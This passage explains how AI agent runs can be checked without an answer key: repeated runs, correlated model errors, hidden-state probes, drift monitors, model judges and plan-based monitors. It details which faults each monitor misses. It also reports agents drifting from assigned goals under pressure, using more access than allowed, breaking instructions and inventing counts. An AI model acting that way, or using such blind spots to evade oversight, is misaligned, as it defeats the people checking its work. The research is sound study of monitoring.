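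Changing the input can also reveal that answers agree for a bad reason. Althoubi recounts that when Ding shuffled the answer options of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the earlier agreement had come from the position of an option, and repeating the questions with the options in the same order would never have revealed this.

### How consistent the newest models are

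*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A variant might change a name, the order of the clauses or the layout of an image. Each model answered every question six times.

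The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to calculate how often a model would get a whole family right, meaning all four tries at each of its four questions. The same five models averaged 86%. If every try had failed independently 3% of the time, all 16 would have succeeded in only 61% of families (0.97^16), so the failures must cluster on particular questions.

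A check that compares repeated answers needs failures that don't repeat. The published scores show how often four tries at the same question would have mixed results:

| Model | Right every time | Right sometimes | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

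Repeating questions would expose many of the small Flash-Lite model's errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, makes few errors, but if it gets a question wrong once, it usually gets it wrong every time. Repetition can still reveal these errors if the wrong answers differ from one another. The percentages don't apply to everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

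Comparing answers to variants of a question might expose more of the stable errors. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions. An agent that always fails on one version of a task will therefore often succeed on a close variant. To find errors this way without an answer key, the tester has to know how the two answers should be related, and some variants in the exam have different correct answers.

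### Programs by independent authors

A different model that does the task itself, instead of just judging the first agent's steps, may not share the first agent's stable errors. Engineers had the same hope for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

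*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

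Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

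In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by having AI agents from several companies write the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, more than one of these 48 programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same mistake in geometry, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the outputs of such a pair would probably not reveal the errors.

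Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. A second program is good protection against an unusual mistake but not against a common one, since a group of three in which two programs shared the geometry mistake still failed up to 419 times.

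### Mistakes that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. In one public collection of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a second model for its accuracy may therefore make it more likely to share the first model's errors.

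This 60% isn't the same as the 60% in the invoice example, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong. The share of the first model's errors that the second repeats is

P(second is wrong | first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both are wrong).

If a second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, the second model repeats 30% of the first model's errors. Comparing their answers can expose the other 70%.

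The rate of shared errors depends heavily on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so flagging every disagreement would have caught most of the wrong majorities. But it would also have flagged correct majority answers whenever a single weak model made a mistake.

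*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had better results with a panel of four models from different families. All four agreed on a wrong answer to only 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, every model gave the energy released by a reaction as 1,900 kJ/mol, while the expected answer was 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity expressed per gram. This resembles the net-for-gross mistake, in which the calculation is right but answers a different question from the one intended.

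Models also share errors on tasks that are not multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for people as well as models, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

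People may therefore make better second checkers than their accuracy alone suggests. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and among the hardest tasks for models. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, while the other three caused few failures. A bookkeeper who checks a sample of invoices will make mistakes, but often on different invoices from the agent.

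### Costs and actions that can't be repeated

Running an agent three times roughly triples the cost. Mehta's three runs cost between 3 and 15 cents per question, which is little for a supplier payment but adds up over millions of small tasks. In the invoice example, the department would pay for 1,000 extra runs to expose 40 errors, or 25 per error. It could save money by repeating only the batches with the largest sums.

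The comparison also comes late, because it needs finished answers. Mehta tried to predict failure earlier, from whether the runs took the same second step, but the AUROC was only between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Reducing randomness can also make an agent's runs agree without reducing its errors. In a small test of 20 questions, Claude and Gemini took the same sequence of actions every time when randomness was set to zero, but their accuracy was the same as with more randomness.

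Running the agent repeatedly is harmless if it only reads invoices and reports a sum. If it also pays them, it could pay every supplier ten times in ten runs. Or it might find all the invoices marked as paid on the second run and report that the department owes nothing, which would raise an alarm even if the first sum was right. Mehta's agents avoided this problem because they only searched a fixed collection of documents. Mehta notes that the runs would no longer be independent if earlier ones could change a shared database.

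The harness can avoid this problem by stopping each run before the payment. It then compares the lists of payments the runs planned and, if they agree, carries out one of them. This doesn't catch errors made during payment, such as sending a transfer again because the bank's confirmation was slow. It also doesn't work if the agent has to act before it can plan the next step, for example by placing an order to find out whether a supplier can deliver. Developers can run such an agent on a copy of the company's systems with simulated suppliers, but the runs may then agree on a plan that fails with the real suppliers.

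## Reading the model's internal states

Anyone who hosts an agent's model can also check a run by examining the numbers the model computes as it works, without querying the model or repeating the task.

### From internal states to a score

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and updates this vector at each layer. These vectors are the model's internal states. Laguna-XS.2, an open model, has 40 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

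The model turns the vector from the last layer into a probability for every possible next token. These *token probabilities* can reveal uncertainty, for example when the next digit of a sum has a 55% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 0. But they are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. If an agent could start its report equally well with "The total is" or "We owe", each opening may get only a moderate probability. And if the agent copies a wrong amount from its notes, the digits get a high probability, because copied text is easy to predict.

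A probe uses the vectors themselves. To train one, researchers collect runs that they know succeeded or failed, and save a vector h from each. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for the successful runs and low for the failed ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. If vectors had only two numbers, a probe might have weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of 1. A new run with the vector (0.5, 1) would score 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 + 1 = −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance of success.

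A probe has the same limits as every other internal check. The model's weights and the text it has processed determine its internal states, so researchers can recompute them later by feeding a stored run back into the model. A probe therefore gives two runs with the same text the same score, even if the price list in the text is outdated in one run and still valid in the other.

### Three small models on coding tasks

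*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tested such checks on three small open coding models. Each model attempted 200 tasks that involved controlling an operating system with Bash commands, 1,014 that involved querying a database with SQL, and 971 that involved writing short Python functions. The models had one attempt at each task, with up to ten turns.

The study's probe takes the last-layer vector at the end of each action and averages these vectors over the run. With thousands of numbers per vector and only about 160 Bash runs to train on, a probe could separate successes from failures perfectly by chance. The researchers therefore compressed each average to 64 numbers and tested the probe only on runs it hadn't been trained on.

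They also measured how far the states move during a run. One of their measures for two successive states is

distance = 1 − (h₁·h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|),

which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A classifier combines 28 measurements of this sort, such as how much the state changes when the agent moves from reasoning to action or receives feedback.

The study compared these methods with two that use only token probabilities. One averages the probabilities over the whole run. The other uses 48 features of the run, including how the probabilities change from step to step. All four methods learned from the same labelled runs. This table gives their AUROC:

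| Model and tasks | Tasks solved | Average probability | Changes in probability | Movement of states | Probe on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
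| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A method based on internal states came first in all nine settings. Its average lead was 0.22 over the average probability but only 0.07 over the method that follows changes in probability. These figures slightly overstate the advantage because they use whichever internal method did better in each setting. Compared separately with the method that follows changes in probability, the probe did better in eight of nine comparisons and the movement of states did better in five.

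The smaller lead makes sense, because a failing run often looks different from the outside. The agent may become less certain after an error message or take more steps than usual. The 48 features preserve some of these signs, which an average over the whole run mostly hides. The internal states reflect the same events, so much of what a probe detects could probably be detected without one.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

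A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting that a task is hard, even if it detects nothing wrong with the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two problems from SWE-bench Verified that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a probe gives every run of the easy problem a 10% risk of failure and every run of the hard one a 90% risk. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and 18 are ties, so its AUROC is 0.90. Among runs of the same problem, its AUROC is 0.5 because they all get the same score.

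In general,

overall AUROC = s × AUROC within tasks + (1 − s) × AUROC across tasks,

where s is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, s was at most 0.07%, so the overall figure contained almost no information about whether a check could tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

If researchers run each task only once, s is zero. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that such experiments can't distinguish task difficulty from errors in the run, however high the AUROC. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* had one run per task, so its probe may detect errors, difficulty or both.

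Bulut also reconstructed an experiment in which a probe predicted whether an answer would be right from the first four tokens of the model's reasoning. The reconstructed probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. An estimate of each problem's difficulty, made without using the model's reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

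A probe that predicts failure very early may be detecting a hard task rather than a mistake. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on two small agents predicted failure after a single round of a crafting game, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. For one agent in a simulated web shop, the AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. The rise suggests that the agent's first actions helped the probe predict failure, but they may have shown only that the task was hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes on states from before the model has written anything, so those probes can't be detecting a mistake made during the run.

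Detecting difficulty is still useful. Suppose again that the invoice agent fails on 10% of batches that require the price list and 0.5% of the others. With a probe that detects only whether a batch requires the list, the bookkeepers could check the batches that need it first. However, a simple program that searches for invoices without amounts could identify the same batches, and neither method would show which of them went wrong.

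### Larger models

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They saved the program after every edit and ran the suite's tests on it. Their probes predicted from the models' internal states whether the current program would pass, with an AUROC as high as 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. States from the middle layers were the most informative. Both models are far smaller than the leading closed ones.

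Some of this may come from probes detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, since the original program always fails the tests. Silva and colleagues also had probes predict the results of future edits. For Laguna, this worked better than chance about 25 steps ahead, and a weak signal remained at 50 steps, with an AUROC of about 0.52 on one suite and 0.60 on the other. A signal that barely fades with distance could again reflect the difficulty of the task.

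Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this possibility on the SWE-bench Verified runs from the same collection, with ten attempts at each task. They trained probes on the states after one, three, five and ten turns to predict whether the run would succeed, and compared only attempts at the same task. The average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. The probes could identify which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, so the states contained plenty of information, but hardly any about whether the run would succeed.

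This doesn't rule out a weak signal. For Laguna, the data exclude an AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. The result also covers only the first ten turns, and errors may become easier to detect later. Using visible features of complete runs instead of internal states raised the AUROC within tasks to 0.656.

Stronger models may be harder to monitor in this way. In another collection, with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failures from the visible runs. The AUROC within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Those predictions didn't use internal states, so a probe might do better. For the leading closed models, only the companies that own them can test this.

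### What a model contains and what it reports

A model's internal states can contain information about an error that its answer does not include. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models chains of arithmetic problems in which an earlier result had been replaced with a wrong one. A probe of the models' internal states distinguished these chains from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98. When the models had to state their confidence on a scale, they almost always gave one of two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

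The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Its score is similar whether the model notices an incorrect figure and recovers or carries on with it. The test also used errors that contradict the record, which a calculator could have found without access to the model.

When the researchers told the models to recheck their work after one of the probe's alarms, the models changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as they corrected wrong ones. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers pushed a model's states in the direction that a probe associated with correct answers. This didn't consistently make the answers more accurate. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use, or that isn't enough to correct the error.

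In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it uses and the information it can draw on when assessing itself. Agolli cites an experiment that compared a probe with the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true. On one set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 and the model's verdict had an AUROC of 0.74.

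Researchers have also asked whether models have *privileged access* to their own states, meaning information about themselves that an outsider couldn't get from their behaviour. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' token probabilities. In a third, researchers added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's states and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Agolli reports that the best models named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions.

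van Duijn and colleagues find even less evidence that models use such information to control what they do next. Results from agents at work are consistent with this, although they don't involve internal states. In *FeatureArc*, agents failed to notice their earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They did notice in 50 stages, and repaired the error in 34 of them. Wang and colleagues found that an agent or a tool had flagged something wrong in 31% of failed runs, but that no response had removed the error. This looks worse than it is, because a run in which the agent repaired its error would probably have succeeded and so wouldn't be in their sample.

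Agolli argues that an agent shouldn't always give up a conclusion that it judges unjustified. In an invented example, a reviewer has warned an agent about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning. The agent decides which to keep using an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. Its self-assessment can't use this signal but still judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly. Yet of the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and its self-assessment rejects, 57 are sound. Giving the self-assessment a veto would therefore do more harm than good, although its objections are still a good reason to check those 101 conclusions. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current system works like this.

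### Training labels and new tasks

A trained probe can score a new run without ground truth, but training it requires old runs that someone has labeled as successes or failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* took its labels from the test programs and reference answers of an existing suite, and had to exclude 19 SQL tasks because the reference answers were faulty. Silva and colleagues took some of their labels from SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks broken. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict the tests' mistakes.

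The accounts department could label runs by giving the agent old batches with settled totals. But a good agent produces few failures to learn from. If it gets 95% of batches right, 500 batches will produce only about 25 failed runs, and perhaps none with an outdated price list.

Finding the faulty step takes more detailed labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trains a probe to find it, which requires someone to mark the failing step in every training run. People can disagree about which step that is. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the error earlier than the step that human annotators had called decisive, partly because the two groups used different definitions.

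A probe may also work less well on tasks unlike those in its training data. When Silva and colleagues trained probes on one of their two coding suites and tested them on the other, the AUROC for predicting whether a program was correct or had improved fell by 0.04 to 0.09. The two suites are similar, though, and the agents used the same models and harness on both. The performance of another probe, which predicted whether the code had syntax errors, fell almost to chance. Nearly all the programs in SWE-bench Verified have no such errors, while SWE-Bench Pro includes more programming languages and many more faulty programs. Agolli notes that the probes with an AUROC of 0.85 also transferred poorly to other sets of questions.

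The probe may also stop working if the department replaces the model, because the probe's weights refer to particular positions in the old model's vectors. The new model may store different information in those positions or have vectors of a different length. Even an update to the same model could change the states enough to make the scores unreliable. The department would have to run the updated model on labelled batches to check the scores, and would probably have to train the probe again.

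If the department rents a closed model, only the provider can train and run a probe. The provider would need the department's settled batches to know which totals were right.

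## Monitoring a run for drift

A company that rents a closed model can still see what the agent writes, which tools it calls, how long each call takes and whether the call returns an error. A drift monitor works from signals like these. The company can train it on normal runs alone, without collecting failed ones.

### From steps to an alarm

The monitor first turns each step into a list of numbers, 43 in Dubey's basic version. The first 32 summarise the three-letter sequences in the step's text, four describe the model's token probabilities, and seven record the type of action, the delay, the length of the output and any error.

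Next, the monitor uses the steps so far to predict the numbers for the next step. If the invoice agent has opened twelve files in a row at about a second each, the monitor predicts another quick file opening. The gap between the prediction and what happens is the step's *surprise*. The monitor compares this gap with those in normal runs to compute a score z, which is 0 for a step with average surprise and 1 for a step one standard deviation above average.

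An alarm for any very high z would catch a sudden break but miss a run in which every step is slightly odd. The monitor therefore keeps a *cumulative sum*, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0.

The constant k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from piling up. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a long calm stretch from building up credit that would hide later trouble. With k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 2, five steps could go like this:

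| Step | Surprise z | Calculation | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.8 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 2.4 |

The alarm goes off at step 5, although no single step stands out. If the scores of normal steps follow a bell curve, about 16% of them are 1.0 or higher. If the steps are also independent, four such scores in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,600 tries.

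The allowance can also hide slow drift. If every step scores 0.4, the sum stays at 0, however far the agent moves from where it began. Dubey found that every monitor of this type missed slow goal drift, because each step was easy to predict from the one before.

To set the threshold, Dubey ran the monitor on normal runs that it hadn't learned from, noted the highest sum in each, and chose a value that only a small share of these sums exceeded, such as 5%. The monitor also keeps separate sums for the text, the token probabilities and the actions, and uses whichever is highest, because a change in only four of 43 numbers would otherwise disappear in the average. These separate sums mattered more than the method of prediction. Dubey's predictor is a network with fixed random connections. Only its last stage needs fitting, which takes 1.7 seconds. A conventionally trained network took 68 seconds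 and did better once it had the same separate sums.

### Which faults the monitor caught

Dubey collected 2,823 runs, at least 770 of them with real tools. The agents used three small open models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are old by now. Dubey inserted faults into many of the runs, so the moment when each fault began was known. The detection rates varied widely between data sets:

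| Inserted fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck in a loop | 48–100% on almost all data sets |
| One tool error leads to more | 17–100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine data sets |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% on four of five data sets |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |

The first three faults change what the agent does. But an agent given a wrong document may work just as it would with the right one, so the monitor has little to detect. The same contrast appeared in a collection of 604 runs that Dubey hadn't built. The monitor flagged 51% of the runs in which an agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

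Dubey then added nine measures of the content of tool results, such as whether a result resembles the query and whether its format is valid. This raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 27% to 58% without lowering it for the other faults. But a wrong number in the right format, such as a price from last year's list, still looks normal.

The monitor also needs an agent to run for several steps after a fault before it can detect the fault. On the 1,882 runs from another research group, where it caught only 4.8% of the 771 failures, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the fault, and it caught none of those. It caught 51% of the 53 failures that left at least nine more steps. A cumulative sum therefore suits an agent that works for hours better than one that answers after five tool calls.

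### New models and natural failures

When Dubey's monitor moved to another model without refitting, it ranked runs almost at random and raised alarms on 75% of the sound runs. Refitting solves this and is quick, but it requires normal runs from the same setup as the one being monitored, including the same tools, typical delays and degree of randomness in the model's word choice. If the department switches models, it has to collect new normal runs before the monitor will work again.

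Somebody also has to know that those runs were normal. This kind of monitor doesn't need labelled failures, but if the training runs include batches with wrong totals, it will treat whatever went wrong in them as normal. The department could use settled batches to pick out sound runs, as it would for a probe, so fitting the monitor would also depend on ground truth.

Failures that nobody inserted were much harder to detect. In 30 runs with more randomness than usual, Dubey found 11 natural failures. Seven runs stopped without an answer, three gave invented counts, and one mixed in material its sources didn't support. The monitors, still calibrated for ordinary runs, caught one of the three invented counts. Within this set their AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failed runs tended to look more normal than sound ones. Even after adjustment for the higher randomness, the monitor raised alarms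 on 36% of sound runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a reason to be careful with detection rates for inserted faults, which begin at a definite moment and often change what the agent does. Dubey turned to rule checks for several of these failures.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can read an agent's steps and judge whether the run has gone wrong. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash do this for 161 prompts. The model flagged 55% of the faults (95% interval: 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5% of the sound cases.

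The judge and the monitor missed different faults. The judge flagged all 21 goal changes, which are obvious to a reader who knows the goal. It flagged only 18% of the cases where corrupted content had entered the agent's context, while the monitor caught all of them in the same data set. The corruption in that data set must have left clear traces in the numbers, since the monitor did far worse on wrong documents and garbled data elsewhere.

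Other judges have done worse. In *PrefixGuard*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked unfinished runs no better than a simple statistical detector, and it needed a model call for every step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a Mistral model whether customer service runs had succeeded. It labeled 99% of them failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it gave for that verdict produced an AUROC of 0.43, which is no better than chance. A run counted as a success if the database ended in the correct state, and both successful and failed runs could end with the agent politely transferring the customer to a human.

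Training can make a supervising model better at correcting agents that drift. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that drift through steps that each look reasonable. In one example, an agent finds the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film instead of moving on to the next part of the question. A supervising model read the steps and intervened when it judged this worthwhile. Before training, it raised the agents' scores on seven sets of questions by 1.84 points on average. After training, it raised them by 6.66 points and intervened less than once per task. In a system of five cooperating agents, the untrained supervisor lowered the scores and the trained one raised them by 5.34 points. The training rewarded interventions that led to better results, so it needed tasks with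 results that could be scored.

### Comparing a run with its plan

A monitor can also compare what an agent does with what it was supposed to do. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, LivePlan, for agents that fix software bugs. These agents are told to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and test it. LivePlan sorts every action into one of these phases and applies fixed rules to the sequence, without calling a language model.

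Some rules detect skipped phases, such as submitting a patch without testing it. Others detect repeated actions or a long stretch in a single phase. LivePlan blocks actions that skip a phase or continue a loop. It allows a long stretch in one phase, because a difficult bug may require reading a lot of code. In either case it gives the agent advice, often written by a stronger language model.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
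|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The table gives the share of Python tasks solved in SWE-Bench Pro. The middle column is important because advice from a stronger model should help an agent even without a monitor. For Gemini, most of the gain came from the advice. The monitor improved the timing of the advice and reduced the damage it did. Across the three models, agents given advice on a fixed schedule failed 44 tasks that they had solved on their own, compared with 11 for LivePlan. Some of these failures are due to chance, because agents' behavior varies between runs.

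LivePlan needs a plan, a way to recognise each phase, and limits on how long a phase should last, but it doesn't need to learn from normal runs. Liu and colleagues set the limit for a single phase at seven steps after looking at earlier runs. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in solved tasks and 7.6 in unsolved ones. These averages are close, so the limit probably flags many runs that would have succeeded.

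The invoice agent's plan might be to list the files, open each one, look up missing prices, add the amounts and report the sum. A monitor could then flag the run if the agent reported a sum before it had opened every file. It would not flag the outdated price list, because looking up prices in the wrong list still follows the plan.

### Learning from past failures

If an organisation has kept many finished runs and knows which ones failed, a monitor can learn what tends to come before failure. *PrefixGuard* does this without anyone marking the step where a run went wrong. The developer chooses how far ahead the monitor should look, say three steps. During training, every point within three steps of the end of a failed run counts as a warning sign, and points in successful runs don't. A small network learns to estimate the risk of failure after each step from the actions, tool results and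 error messages so far.

In one test, an agent had to help a customer whose phone couldn't send picture messages. The agent kept repeating the same repairs and never switched the phone from the old 2G network. The monitor raised its first alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20. In a successful run of the same task, the agent changed the network setting and the monitor's risk estimate stayed low.

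The data came from four test suites and included runs by 39 models. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the monitor flagged between 56% and 93% of the failed runs, depending on the suite. Two simpler detectors caught 81% to 100% of the failures on three of the suites, but only just before the run ended, too late to save much. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, because failed and successful runs often look alike early on.

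The study didn't test the monitor on new tasks or new agents. It divided runs at random between training and testing, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks are hard, as some probes do. The accounts department would also have few failed runs to train the monitor on.

The four approaches need different things before they can monitor a run:

| Monitor | What it needs in advance | What triggers an alarm |
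|---|---|---|
| Dubey's drift monitor | Normal runs from the same setup | Steps that differ from the prediction |
| LivePlan | A plan, rules for recognising its phases, and limits taken from earlier runs | A skipped phase, a loop or a long delay |
| *PrefixGuard* | Many finished runs, each marked as a success or a failure | Steps like those before earlier failures |
| Shen and colleagues' supervisor | Training tasks with results that can be scored | A state where advice could change the result |

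### How far agents drift from their goals

An agent has more chances to drift from its assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this drift with a simulated investment fund. They gave the agent a goal, such as maximising profits, then sent it news and emails favouring a different one, such as cutting emissions. Their drift score is the drop in the share of money the agent invests in line with its goal when it is under this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

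All four models drifted, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. A company that lets a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it could run into this problem.

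In programming tasks, pressure also seems to matter more than the length of the run. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke their instructions more often when comments in their environment appealed to a competing value. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

The agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* used small, fast models. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) examined agents using much larger models to build 3D browser games from scratch, with about 1,000 model calls per game. A language model reviewed samples of steps from each quarter of a run. For GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, 96% to 100% of the steps still served the task. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its original plan fell from 100%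 to 91% in the last quarter. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, typically because someone had approved an addition after the agent wrote the plan.

These agents remembered what they were building but didn't build it very well. The best configuration scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. A monitor that checked only for goal drift would have passed almost all of this faulty work.

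In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a clearer decline within runs, mostly with small or older models. On tasks such as tracking account balances, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Some of this fall probably comes from earlier mistakes, since a wrong balance at step 5 makes the balance at step 20 wrong too. Mittal also points out that the steps in between don't look unusual on their own.

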